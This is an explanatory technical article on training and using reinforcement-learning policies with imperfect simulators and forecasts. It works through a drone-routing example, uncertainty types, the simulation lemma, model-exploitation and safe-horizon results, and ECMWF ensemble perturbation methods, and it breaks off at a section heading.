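# Learned policies acting on imperfect world models: how to represent, test and act on model error

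## Acting on a model that is known to be wrong

A policy maps what an agent, such as a robot, a delivery drone or a power grid controller, observes to an action. It is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The network tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually changes to earn more. Rigter (2022) notes in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that this method usually needs a simulator because it relies on a lot of random exploration. In many real domains, nobody can build a perfectly accurate simulator. Other policies use forecasts while they act, for instance of the wind further along a route, and these can also be wrong.

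Engineers often know how a simulator or forecast is wrong because they have compared it with records of what happened and documented the discrepancies. They use it anyway because they have nothing better. This means they have to decide how to represent the known error, how to train a policy that allows for it, and when the policy should take a precaution or ask a person.

### Policies, returns and world models

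The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor γ. In each state the agent takes an action and receives a reward, and the transition probabilities govern which state comes next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

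The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and the weights on all rewards add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. That sum is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead a policy plans. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, meaning the return averaged over all possible random outcomes according to their probabilities.

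*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) starts with an agent that receives only observations and has to build its internal state from them. The MDP is the special case where an observation reveals the whole state of the environment. The general case matters here because no sensor on a drone can detect whether the drone's simulator is right.

A world model is anything that predicts what follows from a situation and, where relevant, an action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026) represents it as a probability distribution over the next state, the next observation and the reward, given the present state and action. According to the paper, specialists in model-based reinforcement learning use the term narrowly, for a learned transition function with a learned reward predictor, while others apply it to various general-purpose simulators. The same formula fits a hand-written physics engine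 and, with the action omitted, a weather forecast, since a drone's actions do not change the wind.

Simulator errors enter the network's weights during training, before the policy is deployed, while forecast errors enter its inputs afterwards. In both cases, the policy favours an action because the model predicts a good result, but the actual result depends on the real world's probabilities. The person responsible therefore has to ask, in either case, how far the policy can rely on the prediction. Simulators also carry the risk of model exploitation, in which a policy learns to score well through the simulator's mistakes and does worse in reality.

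### A drone with two routes

Suppose a company delivers parcels by drone and can send each one by either of two routes. The short route pays 10 when the parcel arrives and −100 when the company loses the drone. The sheltered route is slower and always pays 6. The company replaces any drone it loses, so deliveries continue after a loss.

The company trained its policy in a simulator where the loss rate on the short route is 2%. In the company's flight records, the rate is 2% in four seasons out of five and 12% throughout the fifth.

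If the loss rate is p, a flight by the short route is worth on average

10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p.

At 2% that comes to 7.8, which is 1.8 more than the sheltered route. At 12% it comes to −3.2, which is worse than leaving the parcel in the depot and 9.2 a flight worse than taking the sheltered route. The two routes are equal when 10 − 110p = 6, which gives p = 4/110, or about 3.64%.

This break-even point matters more than the size of the simulator's error. If the true loss rate were 3%, half as high again as the simulator's 2%, the short route would still be worth 6.7 and the policy would still choose correctly. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) quotes George Box's remark that all models are wrong and that it is "inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad". The tiger here is the 12% season, when a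 policy that maximises return in the simulator still takes the short route even though it is the wrong choice.

### Chance, model uncertainty and misspecification

Economists who study decisions divide uncertainty into three kinds. The first is chance, where the outcome is unknown but its probabilities are known. The second is model uncertainty, where the weights to give alternative probability models are unknown. The third is misspecification, where a model gives flawed probabilities in unknown ways. Hansen and Sargent make these distinctions in the book chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*. Hansen and Marinacci (2017), in the lecture slides *Risk, Ambiguity and Model Misspecification*, describe the three as uncertainty within a model, across models and about models. Economists call the first two "risk" and "ambiguity", while engineers often call them "aleatoric" and "epistemic"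 uncertainty.

Even if the company knows that the loss rate is exactly 2%, it cannot predict whether today's drone will come back. This remaining uncertainty is chance, and it largely averages out over many flights. If flights are independent, the average payoff per flight over a season of 100 flights at that rate has a mean of 7.8 and a standard deviation of about 1.5. Over 400 flights, the standard deviation would be half as large.

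Model uncertainty is not knowing whether this is a 2% season or a 12% season. It does not cancel out within the season, because every flight shares the same rate, so the gap of 11 between 7.8 and −3.2 is as wide after 400 flights as after one. Information can reduce it. Rigter makes the same distinction, since more data reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. If bad seasons dependably occurred one year in five, the kind of season could itself be treated as a chance event that happens once a year. But if the records cover ten seasons, the one-in-five estimate rests on two bad ones, and in any case the season's rate is already fixed before the first flight, and the company does not know which rate it is.

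Misspecification, where no setting of the model's parameters reproduces reality, is harder to deal with. Suppose that losses cluster on gusty afternoons. The company's model has one constant loss rate per season, and no value of that constant will produce the pattern. More flights make the estimate of the average rate more precise but don't reveal the afternoon pattern, so the policy misses the obvious remedy of flying the short route in the mornings.

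*Three Layers of Uncertainty* (Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, 2023) uses expert advice to illustrate the three layers. Several experts each give a probability for an event, such as an aircraft accident. Each probability on its own describes chance, the disagreement among the experts is model uncertainty, and the possibility that none of them is right is misspecification.

### What a single probability leaves out

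A confident-looking probability such as the simulator's 2% usually accounts for randomness within the model but not for error in the model itself. It is correct if the model is correct, but this condition is rarely stated next to the number.

The company can do better by averaging, as *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2023) describes. The decision maker gives each candidate model a prior probability, treats the choice of model as the first stage of a lottery and the outcome as the second, and combines the two stages into a single predictive distribution. For the drone, the calculation is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%. At 4%, the short route is worth 5.6, a little less than the sheltered one. Including the bad seasons therefore reverses the decision, even though the short route is better in four seasons out of five.

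The 4% loss rate is an average that matches no season in the records, and it does not distinguish a steady 4% from a mixture of 2% and 12%. The distinction makes no difference for a single flight but a large one over a whole season, because under the mixture the results of the first few flights help predict the rest. The average also covers only the models that went into it. As Hansen and Sargent observe, maximising expected utility under a prior amounts to full confidence in both the prior and the candidate models.

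Preparing for the worst candidate does not close that gap either. A cautious company might judge each route by the less favourable of its two loss rates, and it would then always choose the sheltered one. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues show that a decision maker of this kind is still neutral towards misspecification, since the worst case comes from a list that the decision maker trusts to contain the truth. They add a second group of models to the analysis. "Structured" models are the ones that people hold for a reason, such as a scientific theory. "Unstructured" models are other probability distributions, with no theory behind them, which stand for the ways in which every structured model may be wrong. In the most tractable version of their criterion, which Hansen and Sargent had proposed earlier, the value of an action f is

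V(f) = min over p of { expected utility of f under p + λ · min over q in Q of R(p‖q) }.

Q is the set of structured models, and p ranges over all distributions. R is the relative entropy, which measures how far p departs from q and is zero when they are equal. The number λ sets the penalty for a departure. When λ is infinite, only members of Q count, and the formula reduces to the ordinary worst case over Q. As λ decreases, the decision maker guards against distributions further from Q.

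Suppose the company in the drone example has only the simulator's 2% model, distrusts it, and values money at face value. The sheltered route scores 6 for any λ, because its payoff does not depend on any probability. With λ = 100, the minimum for the short route is at a loss rate of 5.8%, and the route scores 6.07 including the penalty term, barely more than the sheltered route. With λ = 50, the minimum is at a loss rate of 15.6%, and the short route's score drops to 2.56.

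The weak point is λ. Past flights do not determine it, since it reflects concern about what the models built on those flights leave out. Hansen and Sargent describe the choice as a trade-off between considering only the best guess, which ignores adverse possibilities, and considering only bad outcomes, which leads to extreme policies that do poorly in normal conditions. They also describe a trade-off between acting now and waiting to learn more, and argue against treating uncertainty as a reason for passivity, because waiting can do more harm than acting.

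People seem to treat the three kinds of uncertainty differently. In the main experiment by Aydogan and colleagues, 125 university students considered bets worth €20 or nothing on the colour of a card. In some bets, the deck held one of two stated proportions of black cards, with equal probability. In others, the probability of each proportion was unknown (model uncertainty), and in a further group the deck might hold a third, unspecified proportion (misspecification). The students were willing to give up on average 8.4% of their expected payoff to avoid model uncertainty, and another 5.3% to avoid misspecification. Follow-up experiments, one of them with risk professionals, supported the distinction. These results are evidence about what people dislike. A drone company could not take its λ from them, but it has reason to ask its managers about model uncertainty and misspecification separately.

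### Three traditions

Robust reinforcement learning begins with an uncertainty set, a collection of models any of which might be true, and assigns them no probabilities. An MDP with such a set is called a robust MDP, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest worst-case expected return across the set. For the drone, with 2% and 12% in the set, that policy takes the sheltered route on every flight. Nobody has to defend the figure of one in five, but the drone gives up 1.8 per flight in every good season. Rigter names this as the method's main shortcoming, since it may sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases for the sake of a very unlikely one. The result depends heavily on who chooses the set and how wide they make it.

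In the Bayesian approach, the designer puts a probability distribution over the candidate models and revises it as results come in. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey of the field, uses the same MDP, with the same states, actions and discounted return, but does not assume that anyone knows which MDP the agent is in. When a Bayes-adaptive policy chooses an action, it takes into account the information that the outcome will provide. Since the company replaces lost drones, it could fly the short route early in the season partly to find out what kind of season it is, and switch if the losses mount. Whether that is worth the risk depends on the prior, the number of flights left and whether the true model is among the candidates.

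Ensemble weather forecasting developed outside reinforcement learning and deals only with prediction. Forecasters run their model many times from slightly different starting states, often with random changes to its physics as well, and use the disagreement among the runs to measure how uncertain the forecast is. Unlike most builders of simulators, they also get new observations every day, which they can use to check whether their stated uncertainty was accurate. If a fifth of the runs predict dangerous wind on the short route, the drone company has a probability to work with, but it still needs its own values of 10, −100 and 6 to choose a route.

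## Measuring the model's error and limiting how far ahead to plan

The drone company found its 12% seasons by comparing its simulator with flight records. Weather services make the same kind of comparison on a far larger scale. They start their current model from the recorded weather of a past date, run it forward, and compare the result with what happened. Forecasters call this kind of run a hindcast or re-forecast.

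### Forecasts rerun on past dates

Live forecasts accumulate too slowly to document a model's errors. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) releases a new version of its model every year or so, and its *Creation of M-Climate* describes the samples from any one version as "far too small to conclude anything about its true performance levels". To get more samples, ECMWF reruns the model from past dates. In one set-up, it used nine start dates around the current time of year in each of the past 20 years and made 11 runs from each, which gives 1,980 values for every location and lead time (the interval between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes).

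ECMWF's *Detailed model description* covers the version introduced in May 2026. For its forecasts of up to 46 days, the centre now reruns the past 20 years from every second day of the month, again with 11 runs each. It makes these reruns alongside the live forecasts, so the measured errors are those of the version in use. For research, it also keeps longer archives from a single version, such as ECMWF's *Lower-resolution extended-range reforecasts for the period 1959-2023 (47R3)*, which has four start dates a month over 65 years.

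Hindcasts also reveal systematic drift. If a model is on average two degrees too warm in the third week, forecasters can subtract two degrees from its third-week forecasts. *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (de Burgh-Day, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored each model relative to its own average at each lead time, which removes this kind of drift. A policy benefits only if someone applies the same correction to the forecasts it receives.

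Learned models are hard to test on past data because they have usually been trained on it. In the same study, the team at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology tested two neural network weather models, GraphCast and FourCastNetV2, on 456 start dates from 1981 to 2018. Most of those years were in the training data, so the scores probably overstate the models' skill. The only independent period ran from January 2022 to June 2024 and had 60 start dates, too few to include many of the slow tropical and polar fluctuations that the team wanted to study. Both models did well in both periods, which is reassuring but doesn't replace a long independent test.

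The drone company has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose it has ten seasons of records, two of them bad, and holds back three at random to test a simulator fitted to the other seven. The chance that the test contains no bad season is 47%.

### Paired runs and accumulating error

A paired run starts the simulator and the real system from the same state and applies the same actions to both. Any difference between them comes from the model, since the policy's choices are the same. Kieto (*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, 2026) built a tool for this using a computer game in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers and bases. The game served as reality and a learned simulator of it as the world model. The tool compares the two for each of 206 units, one property at a time, and shows each error next to the error from predicting that nothing changes.

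Kieto could save and restore the game's state exactly. A drone company cannot recreate the exact air conditions of a past flight, but it can start its simulator from a logged position and wind, feed in the logged commands, and compare the simulated flight with the logged one. Errors in the wind measurements will cause some of the mismatch.

A model's error can look very different depending on whether the comparison covers one step or a whole rollout. GraphCast and FourCastNetV2 predict the weather six hours ahead, then use that prediction as the starting point for the next step. A four-week forecast takes 112 steps. The models are trained for accuracy over short intervals, which, as de Burgh-Day and colleagues point out, does not guarantee a realistic or stable climate after many steps.

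*Every Fixed Metric Has a Blind Spot* (2026) measured this loss of realism with a neural network trained to score how unrealistic a forecast looks. Between 6 and 192 hours ahead, the scores of four learned models, including GraphCast, progressively worsened, while those of physics-based forecasts stayed flat. A realistic forecast can still put a storm in the wrong place, so this score complements the usual error measures. Forecasts can also lose realism by blurring. In *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025), the predicted humidity patterns become less sharp at longer lead times. A blurred wind forecast will give a drone policy too few strong gusts.

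The most direct way to test a model for a policy is to compare the return the model predicts with the return the policy actually gets. *Dream-MPC* (2026) made this comparison for a method that plans a few steps ahead in a learned model, acts, and plans again. On a two-link pendulum swing-up task, the predicted and actual returns differed little over 30 test episodes. The paper attributes this to the short planning horizon and constant replanning, though it checked only this one task in detail.

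### New policies reach new states

Even a long and careful record shows the model's accuracy only in the situations it contains. A new policy leads to other situations, and because it is trained to maximize predicted returns, it tends to lead to those where the model overestimates returns.

Kieto's experiment shows how large the effect can be. On games like those in its training data, the simulator predicted the right number of tower falls, and 71% of the falls it predicted happened. On games played by the policy trained inside it, the simulator predicted 1.79 times as many falls as occurred, and only 29% of those it predicted were correct. After 200 time steps, its errors in hero and tower health were larger than if it had predicted no change.

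The failure was hard to detect in the simulator. In two training runs, the policy rose to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. During the slower run's collapse, reward in the simulator had a correlation of only 0.23 with real wins. Real kills and deaths had correlations above 0.8 with real wins, because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The simulator rewarded safely gathering experience points too much, and a penalty for dying further encouraged the policy to avoid fights.

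Kieto then continually retrained the simulator on the policy's newest real games. The overcount of tower falls shrank from 79% to 16%, and the average error in a hero's position after 200 steps fell from 22.8 to 9.7 grid cells. To measure how much this improved the policy, Kieto froze the old and retrained simulators and trained the same starting policy in each. The resulting policies won 49.0% and 58.2% of 600 real games, a difference of 9.2 percentage points with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 14.7. All these wins came from playing one side of a lopsided game against a single opponent. The project also used about 46,000 real games, and few drone companies could afford that many test flights.

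The repaired simulator's averages were better, but it still produced fewer than half the real number of hero deaths. The policy took too many risks, dying 3.3 times for every kill. Kieto suspects that the policy's weaknesses follow the simulator's, but has not yet tested this by correcting the simulator's errors one at a time.

### The simulation lemma

There is a theoretical limit on how much damage a given model error can do. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the model's next-state probabilities and the real ones, over all states and actions. Total variation distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a drone survives 98% of flights in the simulator and 88% in reality, the distance is 0.10.

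The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, applies to any policy π. Write J(π) for its expected return in reality, Ĵ(π) for its expected return in the model, and h for the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the model has the rewards right, then

|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)² = δh(h − 1).

The upper bound on the error in a policy's value is proportional to the model's error and grows roughly with the square of the horizon h. One factor of h arises because the model can be wrong at every step, and the other because a mistake can affect all later rewards. If the model's predicted rewards are also off by up to r each, the bound rises by rh.

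The calculation is simpler for a single drone flight. The payoffs range from −100 to 10, a span of 110, so an error of 0.10 in the probabilities can change the value by at most 0.10 × 110 = 11. The value falls by exactly that amount, from 7.8 in the simulator to −3.2 in a bad season.

At long horizons the lemma becomes useless. With h = 100 and δ = 0.02 it permits an error of 198, although no policy can earn more than 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced this to the standard proof, in which the model misplaces a fresh 2% of the probability at every step until it has misplaced more than all of it. They tracked the overlap between the real and the predicted distributions of states instead. At least a fraction 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. This gives

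|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ B, where B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ).

In the same example, B is 66. The improved limit is the best possible, because Lobel and Parr constructed a pair of environments that reaches it.

They also bounded the loss from choosing a policy using an inaccurate model. The policy that scores best in the model is at most 2B worse in reality than the truly best policy, because the model can undervalue the truly best policy by at most B and overvalue the chosen one by at most B.

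### Reversed rankings

As with the drone's break-even point, a value error does no harm if the model still puts the policies in the right order. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, therefore define model exploitation by the ranking. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

The policy π is better than π′ in reality but scores lower in the model. The drone simulator fits this definition in a bad season, when it scores the short route 1.8 higher than the sheltered route, although the sheltered route is actually better by 9.2.

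The paper's main theorem is that such reversals are practically unavoidable when the set of policies contains some policy and every variant made by slightly changing its action probabilities in any or all states. The only exceptions are a model that ranks all policies exactly as reality does, and the trivial case in which all policies have the same value in the model or in reality.

At any policy, the gradient of J points in the direction that raises the real return fastest, and the gradient of Ĵ does the same for the predicted return. If the two gradients point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other, so the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. Avoiding reversals would therefore require the gradients to be parallel at every policy. Any change that leaves J the same would then also leave Ĵ the same, and both would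 rise together, so the rankings would be identical.

The drone makes this concrete. Suppose that the real loss rate on the short route is 1% in the morning and 3% in the afternoon, while the simulator has 2% all day. Its average is right, and so is its advice, because the short route beats the sheltered one at both times. Policy A takes the short route on half of the mornings and half of the afternoons. Policy B takes it on 40% of mornings and 70% of afternoons. For one morning and one afternoon flight together, the values are:

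| | In the simulator | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 13.80 | 13.80 |
| Policy B | 13.98 | 13.65 |

B ranks first in the simulator but second to A in reality. Choosing B over A loses only 0.15, however, and a company that optimised fully in this simulator would always take the short route, which is also best in reality.

The theorem does not show that an imperfect model is dangerous. The reversed policies may differ only slightly, and training may never reach either of them. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not remove the reversals, but it does not make them large. The proof also assumes finite numbers of states and actions. The theorem does not cover a neural network with fewer weights than the environment has states, because such a network cannot vary every probability independently. The gradient argument still applies to it wherever the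 two gradients with respect to its weights point in different directions.

### The safe horizon

To separate large reversals from small ones, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance ε. A model is ε-exploitable if some pair of policies is reversed and the difference exceeds ε both in the model and in reality. With rewards between 0 and 1, this cannot happen for any pair of policies as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

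H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2.

If the model ranks two policies in the wrong order, and the gap between them exceeds ε both in the model and in the real environment, then the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. Each error is at most B, so B must be larger than ε. The safe horizon H is the value of h at which B equals ε.

With ε = 1, which is the largest reward available in a single step, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ:

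| Largest error δ | Safe horizon H |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 6 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps |

Planning about ten times as far therefore requires a model a hundred times as accurate, partly because a fixed tolerance becomes stricter as the total return grows. If the tolerance instead allows reversals of up to 10% of the maximum return, the safe horizon is 1 + 1/(9δ), which is 12 steps at δ = 0.01 and 1,112 at δ = 0.0001.

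For rewards on another scale, ε has to be multiplied by their range. The drone's rewards span 110, from a lost drone to a delivered parcel, so ε = 1 corresponds to 110. To rule out reversals larger than 11, a company would set ε = 0.1. With δ = 0.01, its safe horizon would then be less than four steps.

The tolerance refers to the smaller of the two differences, so it can understate the real loss. The drone's bad-season reversal counts as 1.8, the simulator's margin, although the company really loses 9.2 per flight. Lobel and Parr's result limits the real loss. Within the safe horizon, B is at most ε, so the policy that is best in the model loses at most 2ε.

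If δ is the only information about the model, no formula can give a lower limit, because some pairs of models reach this one. Reversals in typical pairs may be much smaller. The paper compared four pairs at γ = 0.9, where the maximum return is 10, using policies with one adjustable parameter. In the two exploitable pairs, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem ruled out only reversals above 8.79 and 8.52. The pair with the smaller δ had the larger reversal.

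### Estimating the worst-case error

The formula needs the largest error over all states and actions, including those that nobody has recorded. The company can learn little about it from an average over flight logs. Even for one state and action, the company would need about 300 flights under the same conditions without seeing an outcome that has a probability of 1% to be 95% confident that the simulator has not left out such an outcome. For a probability of 0.01%, it would need about 30,000 flights.

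Continuous quantities such as position cause a different problem, because total variation distance ignores how far apart two positions are. If a deterministic simulator puts the drone at 10.00 metres and it is really at 10.01, the two distributions do not overlap. The total variation distance is then 1, the same as if the simulator had put the drone in another city, and with ε = 1 the safe horizon is two steps. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) recommends the Wasserstein distance for such cases. It multiplies the probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other by the distance it moves, so a one-centimetre error counts as one centimetre. Using it to bound the error in value also requires knowing how sharply the expected return changes with position, which is hard to establish near a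 wall.

A measured δ is therefore more useful for warning that a planning horizon may be too long than for certifying that it is safe. If paired flights reveal an error of 0.10 anywhere, δ is at least 0.10, and with ε = 1 the guaranteed horizon is at most about four steps. If they reveal no such error, a longer horizon may still be unsafe.

A policy can still work without the guarantee. Kieto's policy trained in simulated episodes of 1,400 steps and won 70.2% of its real games from the favourable side, but it relied on real games to correct the simulator and to decide which version of the policy to keep. Where such checks are unavailable, a shorter horizon is the easier protection, but it can leave out later consequences. For example, a drone that plans only four steps ahead may not account for needing its battery later.

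### Fitting the simulator to the errors that matter

If some errors matter more than others, the simulator should be most accurate where a policy could exploit it. Standard training minimises the average prediction error on the recorded data. Dann and colleagues propose to look for the simulator that minimises

max over π of |J(π) − Ĵ(π)|,

the largest value error for any policy of interest. Their example is a room with a television showing static. Predicting the static would take up much of a simulator's capacity, but the static has no effect on any policy's return, so a simulator that ignores it is just as good for this purpose.

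Searching through all policies directly is impractical, so the method proceeds in rounds. A second neural network, the critic, learns to tell real next states from simulated ones, which provides an estimate of the one-step error in each situation. A separate policy then trains with that error as its reward, which leads it to the places where the simulator is worst. The data it collects there go into the next round of simulator training. Dann and colleagues proved that the value error of every policy is at most a constant times the highest total error such a policy can accumulate.

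They first tried this in a two-dimensional world with a wall, a narrow gap and a strong downward wind in and before the gap. Data from a random policy contained too few visits to the gap for the simulator to learn the wind. The critic identified this region, the next rounds sampled it heavily, and the final simulator reproduced the wind.

A second experiment used five simulated bodies, from a pendulum to a running robot with 23 state variables, and initial data that under-represented difficult situations such as ground contact. The new method reduced prediction error in those situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with standard training. It also reduced average error for every body except the pendulum, whose average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076 while its error in difficult situations fell from 0.178 to 0.081. That trade-off is worthwhile if the policy must handle difficult situations.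 However, the comparison favours the new method because it could collect new data from those situations, while standard training had only the initial data.

The third experiment compared the methods more evenly and was closer to actual use. Both methods got a million steps in the real environment (here a standard physics simulator), and the standard method collected its data with a policy that sought reward. New policies then trained entirely inside the simulators each method had learned. Policies trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best possible return on all four control tasks, averaged over five runs, while those trained in the standard method's simulators failed on three.

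For a drone company, the obstacle is collecting the data, because the method deliberately sends the vehicle where its behaviour is least predictable. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) tries to repair a simulator without new trials. A person compares pairs of simulated transitions, mainly from situations where several copies of the model make different predictions, and picks the more realistic one. The person judges realism because someone judging success might prefer a path that reaches the goal by passing through a wall.

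With 1,600 such answers, the share of correct predictions in a ten-by-ten maze rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were spread evenly. A program that knew the true rules gave the answers in place of people, and the experiments measured prediction error but did not test whether policies improved. People can probably recognise the mistake when a simulated drone flies through a building, but the company still needs its records to determine whether the loss rate should be 2% or 12%, because people could not tell that from simulated flights.

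## How weather forecasters build model error into a forecast

Forecasters can subtract the average error they find in hindcasts, but the rest of the error changes from day to day. To represent it, they run the model many times with small differences. They then use the spread, which is the standard deviation of the runs around their mean, to estimate how wrong the mean may be.

### Many runs from different starting states

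In 1961, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a simple computer simulation of the weather from printed values that had been rounded from six decimal places to three. The new run soon bore no resemblance to the original. Real measurements contain much larger errors than this rounding, so even a perfect model would eventually give a wrong forecast.

Edward Epstein proposed in 1969 that forecasters should predict a probability distribution. His equations for its mean and variance required too much computation for a full weather model, but in 1974 Cecil Leith showed that a modest number of runs from randomly altered starting states could approximate their results. In *Stochastic representations of model uncertainties at ECMWF*, Leutbecher, Lock and colleagues still regard this as the only feasible approach because the equations of the atmosphere are nonlinear.

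Suppose that the real weather behaves like one more run from the same ensemble, and that the runs have variance σ². A single run then has an expected squared error of 2σ², while the mean of M runs has

(1 + 1/M)σ².

Ten runs bring the error of the ensemble mean down to 1.1σ², so more runs barely improve it. Estimating the probability of rare events takes many more runs, because an event with a probability of 2% will appear, on average, in only one run of a 50-run ensemble.

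ECMWF and the US National Meteorological Center began running regular ensembles in late 1992. They had enough computing power for only a few runs, so they chose the differences in starting conditions carefully. ECMWF calculated singular vectors, the small disturbances that would grow fastest over the first day or two. The US centre let the difference between two runs grow, scaled it down, added it to the next starting state and repeated the process until fast-growing patterns dominated. ECMWF now also estimates the current weather several times, using slightly altered observations.

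### Errors that all the runs share

If every run in an ensemble uses the same model, they all share its errors. Leutbecher and colleagues define model error as the error that would remain if the model started from the exact true state. Model error from the first day becomes part of the starting state for the rest of the forecast and grows like any other error in that state. An ensemble whose runs differ only in their starting states therefore has too little spread, even if those differences are the right size.

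Suppose the drone company's ensemble has a mean forecast of 10 metres per second for the strongest gust on the short route, and any gust above 16 destroys the drone. Errors in the starting state contribute a standard deviation of 3 and model errors contribute 4. If the two are independent, the error of the mean forecast has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. An ensemble that varies only the starting state has a spread of 3, so its spread–skill ratio, the spread divided by the error of the mean, is 0.6.

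With normally distributed errors, the probability of losing the drone is 11.5%, but the estimate from that ensemble is 2.3%. At the payoffs used so far, the short route is worth −2.7, not the 7.5 calculated from the ensemble. The sheltered route becomes the better choice once the standard deviation exceeds about 3.3.

### Multiplying the physics by a random factor

A weather model divides the atmosphere into grid boxes, which are about 9 kilometres wide in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. Many clouds and most turbulence are smaller than a box, so the model uses formulas called parametrizations to estimate their average effect from the conditions in each box. These formulas produce a physics tendency, the rate at which these processes change the temperature, humidity and wind.

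In October 1998, ECMWF started multiplying the tendencies by a random factor:

X′ = (1 + r)X.

Here X is the tendency that the model calculates and r is a random number that differs between runs. If the processes together warm a layer of air by 2 degrees a day, a run with r = 0.5 warms it by 3 degrees a day and a run with r = −0.5 by 1 degree a day. This method is now called stochastically perturbed parametrization tendencies (SPPT).

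The number r varies smoothly across the map and over time. In the version that Leutbecher and colleagues describe, it is the sum of three independent patterns:

| Standard deviation | Correlated over about | Persists for about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 500 km | 6 hours |
| 0.18 | 1,000 km | 3 days |
| 0.06 | 2,000 km | 30 days |

The model keeps r between −1 and 1, so a perturbation can cancel a tendency but not reverse it. The method is simple and originally added less than 2% to the running time.

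SPPT assumes that the error is proportional to the total tendency. Where heating from clouds exactly cancels cooling from radiation, the total is zero and all the runs agree, although both processes are uncertain. SPPT also gives the cooling of clear air the same relative uncertainty as the heating in a thunderstorm, which is much harder to calculate. Because the random factor r is the same throughout a column of air, SPPT can strengthen or weaken the heating but cannot move it higher up.

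ECMWF reduced the perturbation to zero near the ground, where drones fly, to keep the model numerically stable. SPPT also changed the moisture in the air without changing rain and evaporation to match. In ten-year simulations with a climate model, it increased the global imbalance between rain and evaporation from about 0.016 to 0.16 millimetres a day. In 2016, ECMWF added a correction that balanced moisture globally but not locally.

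### Perturbing individual processes

ECMWF replaced SPPT with SPP (stochastically perturbed parametrizations) in cycle 49r1 of its model, introduced in November 2024. SPP makes random changes inside the formulas. Leutbecher, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the physical consistency of ensemble forecasts by using SPP*, list 27 perturbed elements, including the speed at which rain and snow fall and the rate at which clouds mix with the surrounding air. The scientists who develop the formulas identify the uncertain elements. Each element has its own probability distribution and random pattern, with components that last about 3 and 30 days. For example, the model can multiply its measure of how hilly the terrain is within a grid box by anything from 0.36 to 3.

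The model then calculates rain, evaporation and the moisture left in the air from the same altered values, so its moisture budget balances about as well as in an unperturbed run. With SPPT, the local imbalance could be nearly as large as the rainfall.

The effect on forecast quality was mixed. In tests on 282 start dates, tropical temperature forecasts improved by around 10% at some heights, while some tropical wind forecasts became 1 to 2% worse. Forecasts of temperature and wind near the ground improved. SPPT had also happened to offset some of the model's average errors, which increased without it.

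In forecasts two days ahead, the spread of wind speed 10 metres above the ground rose by about 25%. This was apparently too much, because ECMWF revised SPP in the next version, cycle 50r1, to reduce "excessive 10-metre wind spread". That version has been in use since 12 May 2026, and ECMWF plans to introduce its successor in the second quarter of 2027. A drone company that cancels flights when the probability of dangerous wind exceeds a threshold would have to check that threshold after each such change, since the same weather can produce a different probability.

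SPP assumes that the formulas have the right form and that only some of the numbers in them are uncertain. It cannot add a process that the formulas leave out, so misspecification remains a problem. Letting the numbers vary from place to place and day to day helps a little, because a run no longer depends on a single setting. The developers adjusted the distributions repeatedly until the ensemble had about the right spread, so the correct total spread is weak evidence that the range for any one process is correct.

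### Combining different models

If one centre's model leaves out a process, another's may include it. The US and Canadian weather services began pooling their ensembles in the 2000s, and seasonal forecasters often combine models from several centres. Forecasters use the disagreement between these models to represent uncertainty about how to write the equations.

The difficulty is that the models may be wrong in the same way. Suppose that each of n models has an error with standard deviation σ, and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. On average,

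spread² = σ²(1 − ρ), and squared error of the mean = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If four models each have a typical error of σ = 4 metres per second and the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.5, their spread is 2.8 and the typical error of their mean is 3.2, which is close enough for the spread to be a useful guide to the error. With ρ = 0.8, the spread falls to 1.8 and the error rises to 3.7. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, since the error cannot fall below 3.6 and the spread stays at 1.8. High correlations are plausible because weather centres use many of the same observations and published formulas. Hindcasts can measure the correlation in ordinary weather, but they contain few examples of the rare conditions that matter most to the drone company.

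### Inflating the spread in data assimilation

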